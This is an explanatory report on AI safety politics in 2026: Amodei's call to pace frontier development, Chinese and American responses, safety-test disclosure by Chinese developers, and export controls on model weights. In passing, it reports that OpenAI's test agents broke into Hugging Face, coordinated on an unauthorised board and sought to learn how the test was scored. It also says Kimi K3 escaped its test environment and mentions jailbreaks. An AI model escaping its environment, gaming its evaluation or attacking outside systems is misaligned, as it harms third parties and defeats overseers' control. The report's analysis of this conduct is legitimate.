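Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, the first of which had 172 million views. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

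Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting models to behave as people intend, backed Coxon in public. Chen Yuli's *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years. This figure is an expert's judgement, and nobody can check it against past cases. The essay also softens Coxon's warning for its Chinese readers by saying that Coxon fears disaster by the end of the century instead of the end of the decade.

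Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, recalls that in January Amodei thought a slowdown was almost impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons for reversing that position. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers.

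### Weapons, escape and speed

The essay combines three claims that need different evidence: models can help people make weapons, models may escape human control, and companies should slow down.

Amodei names bioterrorism and cyberattacks among the main risks. The evidence includes the attempted misuse of Anthropic's own model and Mindgard's findings on Kimi. These risks require only a person with bad intentions and a model that gives useful answers, regardless of the model's own tendencies or how soon the next model arrives.

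The fear of escape rests largely on an incident at OpenAI in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

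Anthropic has had similar incidents, which Amodei describes as less severe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that the agents' abilities keep growing while their behaviour gets no better. Predictions of growing abilities have held up so far, but whether behaviour improves depends on how well the companies respond to the July break-in.

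The case for slowing down needs more than the other two claims. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models do show deception and cheating that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He insists that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

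- outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's, verify its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

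Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. An evaluator inside Moonshot could have tried to break Kimi's refusals before the company published the weights. But the plan would cover Moonshot only if the company volunteered, Beijing required it, or the third step succeeded. Amodei offers the least detail and the most doubt about that third step. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed embedded monitors of this kind.

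### OpenAI's position

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay. Three days later Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, appeared on stage together at a conference in San Francisco. According to Chen Yuli, Altman rejected the idea that a company should slow down only if others do. He argued that each company is responsible for its own safety and cannot lower its standards because a competitor has.

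This goes further than Amodei's position in one respect, because companies could no longer justify delay by saying they are waiting for China. It is also less demanding for other companies, because each would define its own duty and outsiders would have nothing to enforce. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

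Huang treated safety as an engineering problem. In his view, a company whose product fails its tests should fix it and hold it back until it passes, without turning the failure into a moral question for the whole industry. Huang has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, because it would hurt his company's chip sales. Still, his rule would have been enough to stop Kimi's release if Moonshot had tested for jailbreaks and taken the result seriously.

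### Beijing's reply

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered on 14 September. He said that AI should serve the well-being of all humanity and that every country should encourage open and inclusive development, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). He warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents this as a reply to Amodei's demand for continued limits on chip sales.

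The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan observes that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, summarised in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), accused Amodei of wanting to curb China's development through technological barriers and to shut the country out of global rule-making. The editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, a risk the newspaper evidently considered real.

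The day before, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned in a government outlet that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind services such as power and banking. Chen called for stronger AI security in all areas. The warning was about foreign attackers using powerful tools and had little to do with models escaping. But Chen accepted what the two companies say about their models' ability to hack, which fits awkwardly with the charge of fearmongering made a day later.

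The Straits Times reports a case that supports the Chinese preference for open models. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

### Why the chip controls mattered so much

Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. These requests follow from his plan. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans make six months' progress and the Chinese make twelve, so the lead shrinks to three months. If a chip shortage also halves the Chinese pace, the lead stays at nine.

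Amodei openly wants more than this. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from the Global Times, quotes his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold it back.

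The charge of contradiction is partly fair. Governments can cooperate with a rival on one danger while competing elsewhere, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons. But those agreements accepted a rough balance. Amodei proposes that China agree to move slowly while American policy is meant to weaken its position, and he offers little in return beyond a lower risk of catastrophe. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. According to The News International, Su also said that AI was a core capability for a sovereign state and that Beijing would not put it at risk after years of catching up.

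American critics question the premise as well. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei does not adequately support his claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The answer affects China's decision, because both countries can slow down without losing much if a short lead in AI is worth little, but neither will slow down if that lead decides who dominates the world.

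### Other reasons for Chinese scepticism

A New York Times report of 27 September, reprinted in The Straits Times, adds a cultural explanation to Beijing's confidence that it can shut down a rogue system. It says that Chinese people tend to see AI as part of nature, while Western stories more often end in destruction, and that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. Culture may shape how the public receives such warnings, but it explains official policy poorly, because Chinese committees have been writing since 2024 about machines that seek power.

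Chen Yuli offers a more practical explanation, based on an interview with the analyst Li Yong. Li argues that extreme risks from the most capable models seem further away because Chinese developers are still catching up, so regulators focus on problems they can already see, such as illegal content and data leaks. This argument is less convincing now that Kimi K3 has topped a coding leaderboard and escaped its test environment.

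Li also points out that in the United States the people who know most about the risks work inside private companies. Outsiders learn about these risks from whistleblowers, journalists, lawsuits and hearings in Congress, so the debate is very public. Chen Yuli finds few resignations like Coxon's in China, and few technical teams that voluntarily disclose what their models could do wrong. China's AI industry may therefore have as many worried engineers as the American one, even though fewer of them speak publicly.

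At least one Chinese engineer has spoken up, though mostly about power. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. The post went viral, and Zhang (2026) translates it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year and calls the competition a cruel arms race. He keeps working because he believes other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Amodei, on the other side of the competition, made the same argument in January.

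### The copying dispute

By July, American officials were accusing Moonshot of copying American models. The wider complaint against Chinese companies is about distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can give the new model much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Amodei's essay called for a crackdown on distillation. China has dismissed the American accusations of AI theft as groundless.

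*Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reports that Chinese officials, state media and policy commentators saw the scrutiny of K3 as part of a campaign to contain China's open-weight AI. The article appeared on 23 July, four days before Mindgard first wrote to Moonshot. Mindgard's warning therefore arrived when many in Beijing already regarded foreign criticism of Kimi as an attack. This may have made a real fault easier to dismiss, although Moonshot eventually said it welcomed outside scrutiny.

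Distillation could also affect safety directly. A model trained on another model's answers to coding questions learns to code, but it does not learn when to refuse questions about pathogens unless its developer also collects refusals. If Moonshot did distil an American model, it would still have had to build most of Kimi's resistance to jailbreaks itself. Mindgard's results cannot establish whether Moonshot distilled one, since models with no history of distillation can also be jailbroken.

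### Whose interests the warnings serve

Anthropic had much to gain from looking both powerful and responsible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a possible $30 trillion market. It went public on 19 November in the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that a company gains political weight and a higher valuation when people see its technology as decisive for national security. Expensive safety rules could also shut out smaller competitors and open-source developers.

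These interests explain Amodei's remedies better than they explain the warnings. Limits on chips and distillation hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. Coxon, however, attacked Anthropic when leaving, which is hard to read as advertising for the company. OpenAI also had no commercial reason to want its agents to break into another company. The validity of METR's findings does not depend on the motives of the executives who cited them.

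The American government also did not fit Beijing's description of it well. On 14 September President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said that whoever wins AI wins. He later called talk of extinction a hoax. The Global Times described Amodei's essay as a plan for American dominance on the same day that the president dismissed the essay's central request. Washington did share Amodei's aim of staying ahead of China, which was the part of the essay that worried Beijing most.

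Beijing has rejected a slowdown, Amodei's answer to the problem of speed, without yet offering an answer of its own. TC260's third framework, published on the day Guo spoke, discusses loss of control, and the November essay in *Qiushi* is as frightening as anything Amodei wrote. A government can consistently acknowledge such risks and reject a slowdown, for example because it expects regulation to deal with them or because it does not trust the other side to slow down too. But it then needs rules strong enough to manage the risks. TC260's framework is voluntary, and the current Five-Year Plan promotes the use of AI across the economy.

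### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments were already talking while their newspapers and executives argued. In Manhattan on 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. This probably made agreement easier, since the two sides were furthest apart on that subject. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held alongside trade talks, as candid and constructive.

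President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House also announced the channel, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, judged the visit more pomp than substance.

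The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement kept "artificial intelligence". If American officials take the new name literally, they could limit the safety channel to the most advanced systems and leave out a jailbroken chatbot.

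In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel had therefore probably carried no alerts in its first seven weeks.

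The channel would have done little about Kimi. Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so China would have had to report the flaw in Moonshot's model. Moonshot had not even answered Mindgard. An exchange on testing before release could do more, because a company can still withhold a vulnerable model's weights at that stage.

### What the companies did next

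Anthropic began the first step of Amodei's plan in October, when it gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. OpenAI also disclosed a pause in training that month.

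On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued. Amodei also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement. He praised the new channel with China but still wanted the United States to maintain its export controls, the part of his plan that Beijing objected to most.

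Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. This measure bears most directly on what went wrong with Kimi, since it treats a weak safeguard as a reason to withhold a model. The training delay may matter less. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That gives researchers almost no extra time to make models safer, and Chinese companies almost none to catch up.

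## What DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba test and publish

Chinese rules require DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba to test their public chatbots before launch. The companies publish little about the results, and even less about whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted the releases of nine leading Chinese developers up to mid-September 2026 and found that they published safety results at launch for about one in a hundred.

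Such a low figure does not show what the companies check in private. Some of their checks are for content compliance, which covers material the regulator forbids, such as subversion, obscenity and unlabelled AI video. Tests for catastrophic misuse measure whether a model gives real help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company can run both kinds of test itself, but outside testing can reveal what it would rather not publish.

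### DeepSeek's report on R1

DeepSeek probably published the most detailed safety report of the three companies, attached to its paper on R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about level with an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave a higher rating to R1 combined with its "risk control system", the service filter on DeepSeek's own servers.

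In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability could make such plans more workable, and that other people could weaken its safeguards by training it further. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model with the moderate rating. China Media Project's five-minute jailbreak also casts doubt on the higher rating.

Outside tests have produced worse results. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government institute that later helped to evaluate Kimi K3, tested R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test. R1's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the test to check the 94% figure. A sceptic might still suspect that CAISI chose a comparison that flatters American models,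 because it is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI.

DeepSeek has also disclosed that some of the web pages it collected for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, according to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies AI models. DeepSeek's base model may therefore have learned from those answers indirectly, though the company denied adding such material on purpose in the last phase of the base model's training. The Stanford reviewers noted that DeepSeek did not specify which data it had gathered itself and which came from existing public collections. These disclosures are relevant to the dispute over copying, but not to how the model handles questions about pathogens. DeepSeek set out a formal policy on the risks of its most advanced models only in December 2026, according to *Chinese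 AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

### Yuanbao, Qwen and Kimi

On 2 September 2026, the CAC announced the results of its campaign against AI misuse. According to Xinhua, it said that Tencent and Alibaba had tightened their review of training data and output for Yuanbao and Qwen respectively, and had done more to comply with the labelling rules. It said the same about ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie Bot, but did not mention DeepSeek or Kimi.

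The CAC's statement describes content compliance. Its examples of penalised accounts and sites involved face-swapping, cloned voices and sexually explicit AI characters. The CAC gave no figures for any company and did not explain what "tightened" meant in practice, and it had an interest in showing that its campaign had worked.

Officials in Beijing told platforms to upgrade their review systems to recognise new variants of banned material. This could help against jailbreaks, because a filter that recognises variants should be better at catching disguised requests, but only on subjects the company has set it to look for. If the company hasn't included weapons, the upgrade makes no difference to requests about them.

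Little else is publicly known about how Tencent checks Yuanbao. Alibaba's models have had more outside attention. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research body under the industry ministry, tested 15 models: nine versions of Alibaba's Qwen, four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two DeepSeek models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, covers these tests. CAICT made most of the results anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a poor score belongs to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

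CAICT's regular safety benchmark began in April 2024, but ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that the quarterly results also do not attribute scores to companies. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. That could give the public its first regular scores by company. But a company that expects to do badly need not register, and a certificate may not show how narrowly a model passed.

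Moonshot's own testing is known mainly from an email to Mindgard in which the company claimed a "high refusal rate" without giving a number. Outsiders have also tested Kimi. Ablove and colleagues mapped its political filters in 2025, the British and American institutes measured K3's hacking skills, and Mindgard tried to get past Kimi's refusals. Mindgard's test, which nobody had requested, was the only one of these known to have covered biological weapons.

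| Company | Content compliance | Catastrophic misuse | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | required tests; filter on its website | jailbreak results for R1; no biological or cyber results by July 2025 | CAICT (two models), CAISI, China Media Project |
| Tencent | required tests; tighter review of Yuanbao | none known | none known |
| Alibaba | required tests; tighter review of Qwen | none known | CAICT (nine models), China Media Project |
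| Moonshot | required tests; filter on Kimi's website | refusal tests, with no figures published | British and American institutes (hacking), Mindgard |

### The pledge of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments. China Media Project's partial list of signatories includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei, the security company Qihoo 360 and a ByteDance subsidiary. It does not include Tencent or Moonshot.

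The signatories proposed a system for testing models during development, including red-teaming. Outside China, red-teaming usually means attacking a model as a hostile user would, to find out what it can be made to do. Under the Chinese chatbot standard, it can mean just asking the model questions from the required question banks. A signatory could therefore argue that it had kept its promise by doing what the standard already expected.

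The required tests are therefore poor evidence that anyone kept the pledge. DeepSeek's report on R1 is better evidence, because the company tested jailbreaks on the model and published unflattering conclusions about it. The report appeared nine months after the pledge, although a scientific journal's demands may have influenced the company more than the pledge did. In July 2025, CAICT tested models from three signatories, but it may not have needed the companies' cooperation, because many of their models have open weights.

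However, CAICT's plan to put the commitments into practice has led to little disclosure, and no public audit seems to check whether each company has kept the pledge. China Media Project also jailbroke models from two signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

American companies have not always kept their promises either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments". Critics can document such a retreat when a company has published specific conditions for pausing, but they would find it harder to show that a Chinese signatory had broken a general promise to test.

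### Nine launches out of 857

SemiAnalysis, which is based in California, examined models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the main figures from a Reuters report:

- the nine companies made 857 releases;
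- 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model;
- nine, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch;
- for 813 the researchers found no safety disclosure.

SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, explains that SemiAnalysis looked for concrete results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, tied to a particular model version. A general statement that a company takes safety seriously did not count. The 813 releases without any disclosure make up 94.9% of the total. Another 13 releases belong neither to that group nor to the group with qualifying results, perhaps because their developers discussed safety without giving a result that could be matched to the model.

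Results for another 16 models came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Nine were on time, which leaves six of the 31, whose dates may have been unclear.

A six-week delay matters more for an open-weight model than for a chatbot. A safety report on Kimi K3 published 42 days after launch would have come out on 27 August, a month after people could start downloading the model.

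Of the nine results available at launch, only four described behavioural safety, meaning how a model responds to harmful requests and to attempts to get around its limits. Three launch documents covered the model's capabilities in cyberattacks or biology. So at most three of the 857 releases came with public evidence on the risks that the Kimi case raised, and even those three may have covered only one of those risks.

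The percentages probably make Chinese developers look somewhat worse than they are. Developers often publish a model in several sizes and variants. If a company releases ten versions and reports tests only for the largest, only one of the ten has a matching result, although users may learn a good deal about the other nine from it. The total also includes models released as far back as 2021, when models were much weaker and few developers anywhere tested whether they could help with weapons. Counting only each company's most capable model each year would be more informative.

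SecurityLab calls reasoning models the most noticeable gap because they are advancing fastest and 93% of their releases had no published results. About 7% did have some, a slightly better record than for the whole sample. The figure therefore doesn't show that disclosure is getting worse, but the gap is worrying because of what these models can do.

A single total for nine companies also hides differences between them. Z.ai appears to do better than the rest. SecurityLab reports that its GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper assessment of cyber or biological capabilities. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products and some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. This shows that a developer can disclose more while working under Chinese rules and competing in the same market.

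The count covers only what companies published, and they may have run other tests. Those with public chatbots almost certainly did, because tests are required. LeiTech, a Chinese technology site, argues that not publishing results doesn't necessarily mean a model is unsafe, but that ordinary users tend to assume it does. It compares safety tests to AnTuTu, a smartphone benchmark. Refusing to run AnTuTu looked like a lack of confidence, so manufacturers ran it, and some then tuned their phones to do well only on that benchmark. Developers could do the same with a public safety test by training a model to refuse the known questions while leaving it vulnerable to new ones.

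This is a good reason to change test questions often and keep some of them secret, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because a company can report how often its model resisted attacks without publishing the attacks. Mindgard similarly announced its findings on Kimi but withheld the key details of its method.

### Beside an American system card

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model, which describes the tests they ran and the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded what each developer had published about tests for dangerous abilities up to July 2025. It shows how the system cards differed from Chinese reports on the subjects most relevant to Kimi.

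On biological risk, OpenAI had published results from long written questions, problems that asked the model to help fix a failed virology experiment using text and images, and open questions about laboratory procedures. It had also tested tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. OpenAI included scores for humans and other models so readers could judge whether a result was high. The institute called the level of detail moderate. The institute listed no published biological tests for DeepSeek or Zhipu. DeepSeek's later report on R1 focused on harmful answers and did not measure how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

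The difference on cyberattacks was just as large. Anthropic had tested its model on 58 hacking exercises of its own choosing, covering websites, cryptography, software flaws, reverse engineering and networks. It added three simulated networks and 39 exercises from Cybench, a public benchmark. DeepSeek and Zhipu had again published nothing comparable. However, Anthropic tracked cyber risk without setting a formal threshold, so readers could see how well the model hacked but not what score would have led the company to hold it back.

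DeepSeek compares much better on jailbreaks. For its R1 report, it attacked the model and examined its safety with and without the service's filter. People who download the weights need to know the difference because they run the model without that filter. American system cards usually include jailbreak tests too, but their readers use the models through the company's service, so they have less need to know how the model behaves without the filter.

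These documents are from 2025, and both sides have released many models since. The gap on biology and cyberattacks apparently remained wide in September 2026, when only three Chinese launch documents had covered either subject, by SemiAnalysis's count. Outside testers have partly filled that gap for Z.ai. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable in this area as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and less capable than Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open weights make such testing easier because outside institutes can run the model on their own computers without asking the developer.

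No count like SemiAnalysis's seems to exist for American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably score far higher for their main models, which come with system cards, but lower if the count included every minor version, as the Chinese count may have done. The 3.6% figure shows that Chinese disclosure is rare, but not how much rarer it is than American disclosure. That comparison would require applying the same method to both countries.

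### Results for the regulator

Chinese companies could argue that they owe their test results to the regulator, not the public. Unlike most readers of a system card, a regulator can demand corrections or delay a service. Food and medicine companies also give inspectors material they never publish.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave this view some support. No Chinese company was in the top three, but the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese rules require. They thought binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national risk-management standards, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. Chinese companies are legally required to label their videos, so they can't drop the practice when it becomes inconvenient, as American companies can with voluntary practices.

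The reply is reasonably convincing for content compliance but weak for catastrophic misuse, because the required tests do not have to include questions about weapons. SecurityLab notes that developers of frontier models in China face no compulsory test of dangerous capabilities. A company may therefore have given the CAC everything it asked for and still have no results on biological weapons, in which case the regulator would know as little as the public.

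Enforcement is uncertain even for the tests the standard does contain. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with a note that questions how enforceable its stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Outsiders cannot settle this doubt, because without the companies' reports they cannot check:

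- which version of a model the company tested, and whether it repeated the tests after an update;
- whether any of the questions concerned pathogens, chemical weapons or hacking;
- whether the testers disguised their requests or asked them plainly;
- which questions the model got wrong, and how close it came to failing.

Even when a company publishes a system card, it can choose what goes into it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms under which outsiders tested OpenAI's models. The testers could publish freely about a model already on the market, but work done before release was confidential and needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over which excerpts appeared in its system card. The outside tests finished only after many OpenAI staff were using the model. Still, METR published its full report after OpenAI reviewed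 it, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's summary.

Moonshot could have given the public a useful check by publishing only two refusal rates for questions about weapons, one for plain requests and one for disguised requests, with the number of attempts behind each. Companies building on Kimi could then have seen how well its refusals held up under attack. If Moonshot had never tested disguised requests, they could have inferred that from the missing figure.

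## Conditions on releasing model weights, October to December 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers largely decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, the parameters that cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. The rules on chatbots did not mention weights, and the frameworks that did were voluntary. In October the government proposed export controls that might cover some weights, and Moonshot limited the hacking skills of a new Kimi model before publishing it. In December DeepSeek announced conditions under which it would withhold its weights. Of these measures, only the export controls would bind companies, and they were still a draft.

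### A draft export catalogue

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 new prohibited items and 26 restricted ones. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

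The catalogue also covers hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the catalogue would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code, but only restrict the export of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. This difference is sensible because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, but have much less use for a malware generator.

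The most important question for open weights is what counts as an export. The draft covers deploying AI models that contain restricted technology abroad but excludes access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. A German company could therefore keep using a Chinese model on servers in China but might be unable to get the same model for its own servers in Frankfurt.

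That line also separates models with service filters from those without, though the ministries seem to have drawn it for another reason. Reuters describes the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its rivalry with Washington, and the Global Times writes of preventing the outflow of core technology. An answer sent through a programming interface transfers little technology, even if it helps the recipient attack someone.

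It is unclear whether a developer who posts weights on a public website has deployed them abroad, since the people who download the weights do the deploying, and Chinese export law has little power over users outside China. If the ministries treat the posting itself as an export, the catalogue could become China's first binding control on open weights.

It is also unclear how the ban on malicious-code generation applies to general models, since any model that writes good software can also write some malware. A broad reading would stop the export of nearly every leading Chinese model, three months after Xi Jinping called for the promotion of open-source AI. A narrow reading would cover only purpose-built hacking tools, not Kimi. The narrow reading seems more likely, partly because Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times say that the catalogue will not hinder technological exchange and that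 companies can still export restricted items if they follow the procedures.

The final catalogue was still pending on 22 October, when EconoTimes reported that the proposal requires advance registration for specified exports in the meantime. No final version appears to have followed by early December. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another capable Chinese model, became available for download in the same period.

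Even a final catalogue would probably not have changed Kimi's advice on biological weapons. The reported AI items concern hacking, sensitive state data, chips and government systems. The biomedical items are separate, and nothing in the reports suggests that they cover what a chatbot tells users about pathogens.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking skills

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which is further training on particular tasks after a model has learned from a large body of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

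Moonshot put the model online at once but promised to release the weights by 4 November. It had done the same with Kimi K3 in July, setting the deadline for the weights 11 days after the launch. Outsiders can use such a gap to test a model while its developer can still withhold the weights, though 11 days is short for a serious study of biological risk.

Moonshot said that it used the time before release to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found the launch post unusually frank about how Moonshot had measured and then deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Maier also warned that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights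 were released.

Removing data before training can keep a model from learning a skill, which leaves much less for a jailbreak to find. Training a model to refuse leaves the ability in place, and a jailbreak can bring it out. The protection from removing data is also part of the weights, so it reaches people who download the model. This makes it one of the few safeguards suited to an open model.

K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so cutting data from the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned. K3 has been available to download since July, and the British and American assessment published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Anyone with a copy of K3.1 Pro can also train it on hacking material and restore some of what Moonshot left out.

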